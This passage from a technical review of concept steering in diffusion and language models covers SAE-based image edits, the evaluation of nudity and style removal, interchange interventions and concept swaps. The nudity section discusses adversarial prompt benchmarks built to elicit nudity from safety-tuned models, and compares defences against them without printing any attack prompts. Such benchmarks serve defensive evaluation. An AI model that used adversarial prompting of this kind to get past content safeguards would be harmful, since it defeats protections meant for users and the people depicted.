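| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball beat straight steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice results in Raval and colleagues' table, but on free text it won three comparisons, lost four and tied one. These results only partly support their claim that it consistently outperforms straight steering. Straight steering barely moved Phi on the multiple-choice questions, so part of the gain there may come from a weak baseline. The strengths in the two spaces also aren't directly comparable. The table has no coherence scores, so it doesn't show whether following the curve preserved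 the quality of the text.

A straight push may also work if the vector is edited first. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) removes the parts of the vector that lie along "sharp" directions, where tiny changes cause large and erratic swings in behaviour. On free text, this worked better than adding the full vector in all 25 conditions tested. Steering along the sharp directions alone pushed behaviour the wrong way in 53% to 100% of cases.

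### Choosing the strength after the fact

Many reported results use the best strength from a sweep. This overstates how reliable a method is if the same outputs are used to choose the strength and to measure success. Suppose steering does nothing, but random variation makes an output look like a success 20% of the time. A researcher who tries five strengths for each case and keeps the best will report success in $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, of cases.

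Xu and colleagues state that they chose the best strength separately for each of their 1,000 image edits. With strengths chosen this way, a single feature produced up to 86% of the target-region gain achieved by a method that had access to an example of the desired image. This is a fair estimate for someone who moves a slider and keeps the best picture, but it is too optimistic for a system that has to fix the strength in advance. Raval and colleagues' multiple-choice results are also maxima over the strengths they tried.

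Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, avoided most of the problem by choosing the strength on one set of instructions and measuring the result on another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest narrowing the search by first finding the strength at which the model clearly degenerates, for example because its output stops depending on the prompt. Below that limit, they suggest choosing the strength that produces the most of the concept for an acceptable rise in cross-entropy. A strength chosen this way still needs testing on new prompts. In their theory the best strength varies between prompts, but they leave rules for adapting it to each prompt to future work.

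## Changing one part of an image or video

Kong and colleagues edit images with the three SAEs that they trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, at timesteps 899, 500 and 100, and with the graph that the PC algorithm inferred from the units' activity. To find the units for a concept, they generate images from prompts about it and keep the units that are consistently among the most active. The graph points to related units at the other timesteps, and heat maps of where each unit is active help them decide what it represents. They then steer with

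$$x' = x + \lambda\,D(v)$$

where $x$ is the activation at one timestep, $v$ is an SAE code that contains only the chosen unit, $D$ is the decoder and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. This is the usual addition of a steering vector, except that it happens only at the timestep whose SAE the unit came from. The model carries on from $x'$ without further interference. According to Kong and colleagues, steering at every timestep can introduce artifacts that this matched-timestep injection reduces.

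### Edits to a cat and a drink

One graph describes a cat's face. At timestep 899, unit 3556 is active over the whole face. At timestep 500, unit 3044 covers the centre of the face, and at timestep 100, unit 3066 is active on the eyes and unit 762 on the mouth. Steering the whole-face concept changed the structure of the face and the pattern of the fur. Steering an eye concept changed the shape and colour of the eyes and left the rest of the face intact. Steering unit 1026, which comes from timestep 500, changed only the upper part of the face. It also appears in the graph for a panda, which suggests that it represents something that different animals have in common.

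The edit to the iced drink combines units from two levels. Unit 2212 covers the whole cup, and unit 3372, at the middle level, is active mainly on the ice cubes. Kong and colleagues raised the cup unit to get a new version of the drink and lowered the ice unit to remove the ice, while the background stayed the same. They made a similar pair of edits to a dog wearing a crown. Methods that steer a single layer had trouble with these combinations, and in some attempts they replaced the drink with a person or changed the dog's background.

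These are the paper's clearest examples of fine-grained control, but a user can't tell from a few successful edits how often the same edit would fail. The eye edit may also have stayed near the eyes for a simpler reason. If $v$ holds the values that the unit already had in the picture, then at that timestep the edit doesn't change patches where the unit is inactive. The picture is also nearly finished at timestep 100, so a change has little time to spread. Both effects would keep an edit local even if the unit mixed several concepts.

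### Timesteps as levels of a hierarchy

Kong and colleagues argue that the timesteps form a hierarchy because, in their deactivation test, LPIPS fell from 0.220 at timestep 899 to 0.020 at 500 and 0.002 at 100. But a change at 899 passes through nearly all of the denoising, and each later step takes the altered image as its input. The scores rise about tenfold for every 400 timesteps. If each step enlarged any difference by a constant proportion, random changes of a fixed size would produce the same pattern without any hierarchy of concepts. A fair control would make random changes of matched size at each timestep and compare the results.

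The spatial measurements are better evidence because they don't depend on how later steps process a change. Across 1,000 images, Kong and colleagues measured the share of the picture where the most active unit was active.

| Timestep | Most active unit | Average of the ten most active |
|---|---|---|
| 899 | 53% | 24% |
| 500 | 30% | 17% |
| 100 | 27% | 15% |

Units at timestep 899 cover more of the picture, but the difference between timesteps 500 and 100 is small, so the measurements support a division into early and late better than one into three levels. They also don't test the links in the graph. A researcher could test a link between a face unit and an eye unit by steering the face unit and checking whether the eye unit's later activity changes more than that of eye units not linked to that face unit.

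The number of units allowed to be active also matters. Kong and colleagues generated 100 pictures of pandas and compared SAEs with 4, 10 and 100 active units at timestep 500. They measured how much the units' heat maps overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical maps), and how much of the picture the maps covered together.

| Active units | Overlap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.108 ± 0.128 | 26% ± 17 |
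| 10 | 0.089 ± 0.079 | 48% ± 13 |
| 100 | 0.235 ± 0.132 | 37% ± 17 |

Allowing 100 active units clearly increased the overlap, which fits the theory's emphasis on sparsity. The difference in overlap between 4 and 10 active units is well within the spread, but 10 gave better coverage. Separate heat maps show that units are active in different places, but not that each controls a different concept.

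### Three measured edits

Kong and colleagues report quantitative results for three editing tasks: adding a tabby pattern to a cat's face, adding mountains to a landscape, and replacing a rock with a textured tree stump. They compared their method with ordinary text-guided editing and with SAE steering that ignores the hierarchy. They used CLIP-I to measure how similar the edited image is to the original, and CLIP-T to measure how well it fits the text describing the edit.

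| Edit and score | Text-guided | SAE without hierarchy | SAE with hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby, CLIP-I | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.93 ± 0.04 |
| Tabby, CLIP-T | 0.27 ± 0.00 | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.01 |
| Mountains, CLIP-I | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| Mountains, CLIP-T | 0.33 ± 0.01 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | 0.33 ± 0.01 |
| Stump, CLIP-I | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
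| Stump, CLIP-T | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.29 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.01 |

In the published table, the arrow beside CLIP-I indicates that lower is better, but according to the caption, higher is better. The caption must be right, because an image identical to the original would have the highest possible CLIP-I.

Read that way, the method's advantage is that it preserves the picture. Its edits fit the text about as well as those of text-guided editing. Preservation improved most for the mountains, from 0.84 to 0.91. The gain over text-guided editing is smaller than the spreads for the tabby pattern (0.02) and slightly larger than the spreads for the stump (0.03 against 0.02). The table also lacks CLIP-T scores for the unedited images, which would show how much of each edit took place. A method that made only faint changes would have a high CLIP-I score, and its CLIP-T score could still be close to the others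 if the original image already fitted most of the description.

The comparison with the non-hierarchical SAE is more favourable, especially for the tabby pattern (0.93 against 0.83). It is evidence that steering at a suitable timestep helps, but weaker evidence for the causal graph, because a researcher could find a timestep by trial and error and inject the unit there without knowing the graph. The graph may still save work. Kong and colleagues argue that someone who wants to change a tree stump's texture has to search only the detail units connected to the stump, instead of every unit at every timestep.

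### Removing nudity

Pushing a concept's unit down should remove the concept from the model's pictures. Kong and colleagues tested this for nudity on four sets of prompts: I2P, Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. The last three contain adversarial prompts, which elicit nudity even from models that are supposed to avoid it. The score is the percentage of images in which an automatic detector finds nudity.

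In Kong and colleagues' own table, their method averages 1.05% on Ring-A-Bell, while MACE, which changes the model's weights, averages 0.70%. The table therefore doesn't support their claim to the best result on all the benchmarks. The percentages match 95 prompts in each of Ring-A-Bell's three parts, so MACE is ahead by only one image in 285, which is too little to call either method better.

A larger problem is that the UnlearnDiffAtk entries for seven of the competing methods are identical to the I2P entries in the same rows. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, report results for the same seven methods, but their two columns differ. For ESD, for example, they report 9.27% on P4D, 15.49% on UnlearnDiffAtk and 2.87% on I2P, while Kong and colleagues list 15.49% under P4D and 2.87% under UnlearnDiffAtk. All seven rows show the same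 pattern, so Kong and colleagues' numbers are probably shifted by one column.

The values in the table below come from Jain and colleagues, except those for the last two methods, which come from Kong and colleagues. FID measures how far the statistics of a model's images are from those of real photographs. Here it is computed for ordinary prompts, and lower is better.

| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell, average | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
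|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unchanged | 17.8 | 88.8 | 98.7 | 69.7 | 16.7 |
| ESD | 2.87 | 28.4 | 9.27 | 15.49 | 18.2 |
| RECE | 0.72 | 4.9 | 21.77 | 5.63 | 17.7 |
| SAFREE | 1.45 | 46.3 | 40.82 | 10.56 | 19.3 |
| MACE | 1.51 | 0.7 | 2.72 | 2.82 | 16.8 |
| TraSCE | 0.45 | 1.8 | 3.97 | 0.70 | 17.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.26 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.8 |
| Unlearn-Saliency | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.2 |
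| ConceptSteer | 0.36 | 7.0 | 1.99 | 2.11 | 18.7 |
| Kong and colleagues | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.66 | 2.11 | 17.0 |

The correction helps Kong and colleagues. In their printed column, eight methods beat their 2.11% on UnlearnDiffAtk, but with the corrected values only TraSCE of those eight still does. However, their comparison leaves out AdvUnlearn and Unlearn-Saliency, which both scored zero on all three adversarial sets. Unlearn-Saliency made the images much worse. AdvUnlearn reduced their quality less, with an FID of 18.8 against 17.0 for the steered model. Steering is therefore a very good compromise between removing nudity and keeping image quality, and it doesn't change the weights, but it is not the most thorough way to remove the concept.

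The claim that ordinary images keep fitting their prompts also needs a correction. Kong and colleagues report a CLIP score of 31.3 both with and without steering, and scores of about 30 for many competitors. Those competitors' scores match the ones reported by Jain and colleagues, who measured 30.4 for the unchanged model on the same scale. Compared with 30.4, ESD lost 0.2 points, rather than the 1.1 it appears to lose in Kong and colleagues' table. Steering caused no measurable loss, but several competitors also lost very little.

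ConceptSteer is the most informative comparison because it also steers with an SAE, though one trained on the prompt's text embeddings rather than on the image network. No identifiability theorem supports it. It matches the hierarchical method on UnlearnDiffAtk and scores about the same on I2P and P4D, but does clearly worse on Ring-A-Bell.

TraSCE, the method of Jain and colleagues, needs no internal concept at all. It improves on negative prompting, in which a user lists what the picture should not contain. At each timestep, the model predicts the noise in the image once for the user's prompt ($\epsilon_p$) and once for the list of unwanted things ($\epsilon_n$). The standard rule combines them with a strength $s$:

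$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_n + s\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_n)$$

If an adversarial prompt makes the two predictions equal, the difference vanishes and the model is left with $\epsilon_n$, its prediction for exactly the content that the user wanted to avoid. TraSCE starts from the prediction for an empty prompt, $\epsilon_\emptyset$, instead:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\emptyset + s\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_n)$$

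When the predictions coincide, the model now defaults to a neutral picture. A second component adjusts the image slightly to bring predictions that are already close even closer. With both components, the average on Ring-A-Bell fell to 1.8%, compared with 27% for standard negative prompting. So a method can score low on these benchmarks without finding the variable through which the model represents nudity.

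Removing whole objects had more side effects. In a test with ten kinds of object, TraSCE reduced recognition of the unwanted kind to 0.06%, but accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 55.8%.

### A larger model and artistic styles

Kong and colleagues repeated the nudity experiment on Flux.1-Schnell, a model with 12 billion parameters and a different architecture. It makes an image in four steps, numbered 0 to 3, so timesteps 899, 500 and 100 have no direct counterpart. The SAEs have 12,288 units, of which 20 can be active. Steering reduced nudity on Ring-A-Bell from 51.6% to 7.0%, on P4D from 27.2% to 3.3% and on UnlearnDiffAtk from 19.7% to 4.9%. FID rose from 22.9 to 24.4, a larger loss of quality than on the older model.

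The effect also appears in a modern architecture, but this result adds little support for steering at matched timesteps. Kong and colleagues steered the nudity feature at three of the four steps (1, 2 and 3), which is close to the all-timestep steering that matched injection was meant to replace.

Results for artistic styles show more of a trade-off. When steering pushed down the unit for Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o still recognised the style in 30% of the images that should have lost it, down from 95%. The rate was 35% for SAFREE and 95% for UCE, a method that edits the model's weights. Recognition of other artists' styles fell from 95% to 88% under steering, but was 98% under UCE.

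The effect on unrelated styles is clearer in LPIPS, which measures how far images moved from the originals. They moved by 0.26 under steering, 0.05 under UCE and 0.08 under RECE. When the style being removed was that of the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan, the scores were 0.20, 0.03 and 0.04. UCE barely removed either style, which partly explains why it changed other images so little. RECE reduced recognition of McKernan's style from 80% to 55%, compared with 35% for steering, but changed unrelated images only one fifth as much by LPIPS. Steering is therefore the better choice for removing the style, but perhaps not for a user who mainly wants other images left unchanged.

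### What changes outside the edited region

None of these scores separates the part of a picture that should change from the part that should stay. Xu and colleagues measured the two separately in D-Scope, released in September 2026. Their benchmark pairs each of 100 target concepts with ten contexts, giving 1,000 cases such as a red dress or a wooden table. In some contexts the original prompt doesn't specify the attribute, and in others it specifies something that conflicts with the target.

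D-Scope chooses a feature based on the image patches that activate it. For each feature, Xu and colleagues collect the 64 patches with the strongest activation, each from a different image. They convert the patches into lists of numbers with SigLIP 2, a model that places images and texts in a common space, and take a weighted average. A direct search for a text such as "red dress" returns the feature whose average is most similar to the text's numbers. This may be a feature for dresses rather than redness, so a contrastive search subtracts the numbers for "dress" from those for "red dress" and returns the feature whose average is closest to the difference.

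The method adds the chosen feature's direction only inside an outline of the target object. Xu and colleagues compared it with two reference methods that use information a user wouldn't normally have. The first generates a new picture from a rewritten prompt and the same starting noise. The second takes the difference between the activations of the original picture and the new one, and adds this dense direction inside the same outline.

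In the table, the first number in each pair is the gain in the target region, measured by SigLIP 2 and multiplied by 1,000. The second is the LPIPS change outside that region. The feature results are averages over 15 dictionaries.

| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 / 0.393 | 36.4 / 0.290 | 39.3 / 0.421 |
| Dense direction | 38.8 / 0.147 | 29.0 / 0.060 | 34.8 / 0.219 |
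| One feature, direct search | 21.8 / 0.161 | 17.9 / 0.058 | 19.8 / 0.222 |
| One feature, contrastive search | 30.6 / 0.160 | 19.9 / 0.052 | 28.4 / 0.239 |

Steering preserves the surroundings much better than rewriting the prompt does. On SANA-Sprint, steering a single feature achieved about 80% of the rewritten prompt's gain with 40% as much change to the surroundings. This is probably mostly because of the outline, since the dense direction, which blends everything that differs between two pictures, does about as well. On SANA-Sprint and SANA, the dense direction produced a larger gain than the single feature and changed the surroundings less. If edits stayed local because they isolated one concept, the single feature should have done better.

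Contrastive search improved the edit for every dictionary on all three models. The average change outside the edited region was about the same on SANA-Sprint, smaller on Nitro-1-PixArt and larger on SANA. A plausible reason, suggested by Xu and colleagues, is that the search selects a feature by the patches that activate it, while the feature's side effects depend on what its decoder direction adds to the model's activations. A feature that matches the concept better therefore may not have a more local effect.

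SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt generate a picture in one step. SANA, from which SANA-Sprint is derived, takes several steps, and Xu and colleagues steer it at each one. With the same dictionaries, the change outside the outline was about 50% larger on SANA than on SANA-Sprint. This fits the earlier point that later steps can spread a change, although the two models differ in other ways. These results use the steering strength that worked best for the target in each case, so weaker steering would probably disturb the surroundings less.

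Xu and colleagues also show that an SAE's reconstruction loss is a poor guide to its usefulness for editing. One of their 150 dictionaries accounted for 99.97% of the variance in the activations, yet only 1.5% of its features were in use. Only 0.5% of a sample of its features had enough activating images for the search, so someone looking for "red" would have almost no features to choose from.

### Removing an object and inserting one

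An SAE feature that removes a concept should also be able to add it. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, tested removal and addition with the same features, using SDXL Turbo and the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained for it. The concepts were 20 objects, such as horses and sandwiches, and the prompts asked for each object in 50 artistic styles.

The comparison includes two earlier methods. SAeUron, by Cywiński and Deja, ranks features by how much more active they are on images of the concept than on other images. It then generates many test images to choose how many features to use and how strongly to suppress them. CASL trains an additional mapping from concepts to SAE features. Baker's method, ESSI, ranks features much as SAeUron does but uses only the patches that contain the object. It selects the smallest set of features, up to 64, that lets a simple classifier detect the object almost as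 well as it could with all of them.

For removal, ESSI replaces the SAE code $z$ with an edited code $\tilde z$, in which it has rescaled only the selected features, and subtracts the difference from the activation:

$$h' = h - W(z - \tilde z)$$

$W$ contains the features' directions. On a patch where none of the selected features is active, the two codes are equal and nothing changes. For insertion, ESSI adds the features' directions to every patch of an existing object, whatever is there already:

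$$h' = h + \alpha\,W v$$

The vector $v$ gives each selected feature its average activation in the SAE's training data and sets the others to zero, and $\alpha$ is the strength.

In the table, "removed" is the share of images in which a classifier no longer recognises the unwanted object. The next two columns give the classifiers' accuracy on the other objects and their styles. For insertion, the score is the change in the classifier's rating for the new object divided by the average change for the 19 other objects. All the strengths come from a search over generated images.

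| Method | Removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Insertion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 93.7% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 2.48 |
| ESSI | 82.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 2.64 |
| CASL, bottleneck layer | 25.4% | 73.8% | 72.0% | 0.63 |

SAeUron and ESSI remove objects with very little effect on other pictures. Insertion looks much less precise. Even with ESSI, the rating for the new object moved only about 2.6 times as far as the rating for a typical other object. Some change in the other ratings is unavoidable, since turning a bear into a sandwich has to lower the rating for bears, but the replaced object is only one of the 19 others and can't easily account for all of the change.

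The two formulas explain part of the gap. Removing horses hardly affects a picture of a sandwich because the horse features are mostly inactive there, whereas insertion shifts every patch in the region. Baker calculates both retention scores from pictures of other objects, so the high scores for removal measure whether pictures without a horse stay the same. They don't measure whether the rest of a picture survives when the horse in it is removed, which is the important question when editing a single part of a picture. The nudity benchmarks have the same limitation because they measure image quality on ordinary prompts.

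CASL's poor results may understate how well the method can work, because He and colleagues developed it for facial attributes in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 50 denoising steps, and Baker applied it to varied objects in a one-step setting. Results also depend heavily on how the steering strengths are set. When Baker set them from cached activations, without generating any images, SAeUron's removal rate fell from 93.7% to 72.2% and ESSI's from 82.7% to 67.6%. In return, feature selection in ESSI needs about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron's combined search for features and strength.

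### Training a model to keep concepts separate

All of these methods look for separate concepts in a trained model, which may not have learned them separately. Developers can instead encourage a model to separate concepts during training. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie et al., 2025) does this to help a model combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways. Someone who has never seen a peacock eating rice can imagine it from seeing a chicken do so, because both birds eat with their beaks.

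By their theorem, a model can generate a new combination if, for every hidden concept in the model, the values that its parents would take already occur together under some combination in the training data. Different concepts can rely on different examples, so the beak and rice can come from the chicken and the colourful tail from other pictures of peacocks. One reason to prefer sparse graphs is that each concept has few parents, so fewer values need to have occurred together.

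HierDiff, the resulting model, starts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and changes how text enters the picture. A language model splits the prompt into three descriptions of parts. The image network then takes its information from the text through

$$A_t = (1 - s(t))\,A_{\text{whole}} + \frac{s(t)}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3} A_{\text{part},m}$$

where each $A$ is what the image patches receive from one description. The weight $s(t)$ rises from 0 at the noisy start to 1 at the end, so the whole prompt governs the layout and the parts govern the detail. Training also penalises overlap between the regions that respond to different parts, for example a pineapple and the beer bottles beside it.

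HierDiff scored 79.3 on DPG-Bench, a test with 1,065 prompts that describe several objects and their relations, compared with 63.2 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most of the gain seems to have other causes than the built-in structure. The developers also replaced the text encoder and trained on new data. When they took out the overlap penalty and then the timed descriptions as well, the scores stayed high:

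| Category | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Neither addition | Timed descriptions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 74.6 | 85.2 ± 2.3 | 83.1 ± 2.5 | 85.8 ± 1.2 |
| Entity | 74.2 | 85.0 ± 0.5 | 86.4 ± 0.6 | 85.2 ± 0.7 |
| Relation | 73.5 | 86.3 ± 1.0 | 87.1 ± 0.6 | 86.8 ± 0.9 |
| Other | 67.8 | 85.6 ± 0.9 | 85.6 ± 0.6 | 87.8 ± 1.5 |

Of the 13.3 points gained on relations between objects, 12.8 came without either addition. The overlap penalty raised scores in the "global" and "other" categories but slightly lowered them for entities and relations. A 4.8-billion-parameter version scored 84.9, about the same as Flux.1-Schnell's 84.8. DPG-Bench tests whether a picture matches a complicated prompt, so these scores don't show whether a user can then change one object and keep the others.

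This theory is in tension with the one behind the cat edits. In *Learning by Analogy*, wholes cause their parts, the view that the selection model was meant to replace. Both papers match early timesteps to wholes and late timesteps to parts, and both cite good images as support. So even if matching concepts to timesteps helps, that can't show which causal graph is correct.

CoVoGAN, a video-generating GAN presented at ICLR 2026, separates concepts in the model's own inputs. It divides the hidden variables behind a clip into those that stay fixed, such as a person's identity, and those that change over time, such as movement. Training keeps the changing part small, which leaves it little room for fixed information. It also makes the changing variables independent of each other given what came before. Under the method's assumptions, each changing variable then corresponds to one true factor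 of motion, so a user could turn a person's head without changing their identity. This one-to-one guarantee covers only motion, so two fixed properties, such as face shape and hair colour, could still be mixed.

Markham and colleagues (2026) add a context module to an existing generative model and train it on data from several contexts, which differ in which concept was intervened on. The module changes its structure to match the context, much as an intervention changes a causal model, and learns to represent the concepts separately. A user can then combine changes that never occurred together in training. Developers can train the whole system from scratch or fine-tune a pretrained model, so they can add this structure to a powerful model they already have.

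Building the structure into the model gives developers a known place to intervene, so users don't have to search through thousands of features whose meaning may change with the next SAE. It also means making the difficult decisions earlier. HierDiff needs descriptions of the parts, CoVoGAN needs assumptions about how motion unfolds, and the context module needs data in which the relevant concepts vary separately. To control a concept that nobody planned for, a user has to retrain the model or go back to searching its activations.

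## Changing one attribute in a language model

Language models allow a stricter test of control than image models do, because many questions have one right answer, while there is no single correct picture of a cat with new eyes. A researcher can therefore write down in advance how each answer should change. The test needs two inputs and a causal model, which specifies how the answers depend on the concept. The researcher copies one internal value from the language model's computation on the second input into its computation on the first. The concept passes if the answers change as the causal model predicts and in no other way.

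### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on explaining networks through simpler causal models, calls this an interchange intervention. The base is the input the model is processing, and the source is the input that supplies the new value. Suppose the base is a question about Paris and the source mentions Tokyo. If some part of the activation holds the city's country, copying that part from the source to the base should make the model place Paris in Japan.

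The causal model determines what should happen to the language of Paris when its country is changed. A network might store country and language as separate facts about each city, or derive the language from the country.

| Question about Paris | Before the swap | Expected if the facts are separate | Expected if they follow from the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Japan | Japan |
| Language | French | French | Japanese |
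| Continent | Europe | Europe | Asia |

The answer "Japanese" is a side effect if country and language are separate facts, but if the language follows from the country, it is the right answer and "French" is the failure. To change the country and keep the language, a user needs a network that stores the two separately, or has to intervene on both.

*CausalGym* (2024) applies interchange interventions to 29 grammatical tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. It scores a swap by a log odds-ratio. If $y_b$ is the right next word for the base, $y_s$ the right one for the source, and $p'$ the model's probabilities after the swap, the score is

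$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_s \mid b)}{p'(y_b \mid b)}\right)$$

A swap with no effect scores zero. If the model gives "is" a probability of 90% and "are" 10% before the swap, and 20% and 80% after it, the score is $\log(9 \times 4)$, or about 3.6. The score compares only these two words, so it doesn't measure whether the swap also changed what the sentence is about.

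RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity in a language model without changing the others. Its questions cover several attributes of cities, Nobel laureates and other entities. Each test swaps in activations from a prompt about a second entity, the source. One score is the share of swaps that give the target attribute the source's value, and the other is the share of answers about other attributes that stay the same. The overall score is their average. A swap that does nothing gets 0 and 1, and copying the entire activation gets roughly 1 and 0, so both useless methods average near 0.5. An overall score of 0.6 is therefore only slightly better than theirs.

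### Distributed alignment search

Copying individual numbers from one activation to another rarely isolates a concept, because each number usually contributes to several. Suppose an activation has two numbers whose sum encodes the country and whose difference, the first minus the second, encodes the language. If Paris is $(3, 1)$ and Tokyo is $(2, 6)$, copying Tokyo's first number into Paris's activation gives $(2, 1)$, which changes both the sum and the difference. Changing only the country should give $(5, 3)$, which has Tokyo's sum of 8 and Paris's difference of 2.

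Distributed alignment search finds the direction, or the small set of directions, that makes such a swap possible. Let $Q$ be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one. The swap is

$$h' = h_b + QQ^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source. The product $QQ^\top$ keeps only the part of their difference that lies in the chosen subspace. In the example, $Q$ has the single column $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The search leaves the language model's weights alone and adjusts $Q$ until the swapped model is as likely as possible to give the answers that the causal model predicts. To separate country from language, the training set can include questions about the language of Paris, with "French" as the right answer after the swap.

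This operation takes the new value from a real input, so unlike addition, it has no steering strength to choose. But it needs a source input and an explicit causal model, so it suits testing a concept better than everyday steering.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, compares ways of finding such variables on four tasks: arithmetic, two sets of multiple-choice questions, and working out who receives something in a sentence. Distributed alignment search did best, while SAE features did no better than the model's own neurons. The search had an advantage because it trains on the predicted answers, whereas an SAE learns its features without them.

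### A subspace that works for the wrong reason

Training on the answers is also the method's main weakness, because a flexible enough search can find a subspace that changes the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has three numbers, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and the model answers "Japan" when $h_2 + h_3$ is positive and "France" when it is negative. The real country variable is $h_3$, which is −0.5 for Paris and 0.5 for Tokyo. $h_2$ is zero on every ordinary input. $h_1$ is −1 for Paris and 1 for Tokyo, but no later layer uses it.

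Swapping along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the activation for Paris from $(-1, 0, -0.5)$ to $(0, 1, -0.5)$, so $h_2 + h_3$ rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and the model answers "Japan". The swap passes the test without changing the country variable. It works because the first number differs between the cities and the second, which is normally inactive, affects the answer.

Testing the subspace on new questions catches some of these cases, but not this one if every question about the country depends on the same sum. A better check is to swap the parts separately. Swapping only the first number has no effect because later layers don't use it, and swapping only the second has no effect because it is zero for both cities. Swapping only the third changes the answer, as swapping a real variable should. Researchers can also repeat the search with a deliberately false causal model, such as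 one with the countries shuffled among the cities. If the search succeeds about as often, its success with the true model is little evidence for that model.

However, a subspace can be correct even if part of it is idle. In a large network, the activation difference between Paris and Tokyo may well contain parts that the later layers don't use for a given question, and a search won't necessarily remove them if they don't worsen its results. The objection is strongest when the only evidence for a subspace is that a search found it by its effects on the output.

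### Editing words and positions in GPT-OSS

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, avoid searching for effects. Their method, DISCOVER, learns to imitate the model's activations, and the effects of its edits play no part in its training. They start from a hypothesis about how a network represents "cats chase dogs". If it just added up one vector per word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. They therefore suppose that the network binds each word (the filler) to its position (the role):

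$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The vector $f_i$ represents a word, such as "cats", and $r_i$ represents its role, such as subject. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a table of products. $W$ and $b$ turn the sum of these tables into an activation, $E$. DISCOVER fits all the vectors, $W$ and $b$ to bring $E$ as close as possible to the model's real activation. To change the subject from cats to lions, a researcher subtracts $W(f_{\text{cats}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}})$ from the real activation and adds $W(f_{\text{lions}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}})$.

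The experiments covered 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with 100 edits of each kind. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three grammatical exercises, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. An edit succeeds if GPT-OSS responds as it would to the edited input. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. In the grammatical exercises, the expected answer is a whole sentence, so the other words must also stay in place.

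The average success rate was 90.3%. McCoy and colleagues report these rates in the main part of the paper:

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Change an element of a list | 99% |
| Change how often a program repeats a list | 100% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Change which variable the function uses | 96% |
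| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

All but one of these are above the average, so other kinds of edit did worse. If each row is one of the 31 kinds, the remaining 21 averaged about 87%. Some failures may be ordinary mistakes, since GPT-OSS gets only 76% of the unedited syllogisms right.

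A further experiment tested whether the edits are specific to grammar. In both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian shifts it from the fifth word to the eighth, but the grammar of the two moves differs. McCoy and colleagues applied the edit for one sentence type to the other and vice versa. Edits applied to their own sentence type succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases. Of the 16 mismatched combinations, 12 succeeded at most 7% of the time, but the other four, all involving relative clauses, succeeded 38% to 61% of the time. The edits therefore depend mainly on sentence structure, as McCoy and colleagues conclude.

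McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the word's own token, rather than that token and every later one. Replacing a word still worked nearly as well, but moving it worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word's own token and spread information about sentence structure over many tokens.

These are probably the best results available for changing one component of a language model's activations, but the tasks are narrow. The calculations have only two forms, with whole numbers from −9 to 9, and the sentences come from a fixed grammar. McCoy and colleagues defined the roles by hand for each task and fitted a separate DISCOVER model to each of 25 layers, using up to 200,000 training examples per task. The experiments took just over 3,000 GPU hours. A user could make the same changes by rewriting the prompt, so the edits are mainly useful as evidence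 of how the model represents structure. An attribute such as politeness has no slot in a sentence, so it isn't obvious what its filler and role would be.

### Swapping concepts inside Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports swaps on much more varied prompts. Most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. The researchers computed a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary by measuring how a small change in the activation affects the chance that the model will produce that token, now or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, so the direction represents a general readiness to mention the word.

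To swap one concept for another, they put the two directions, say for France and China, into the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

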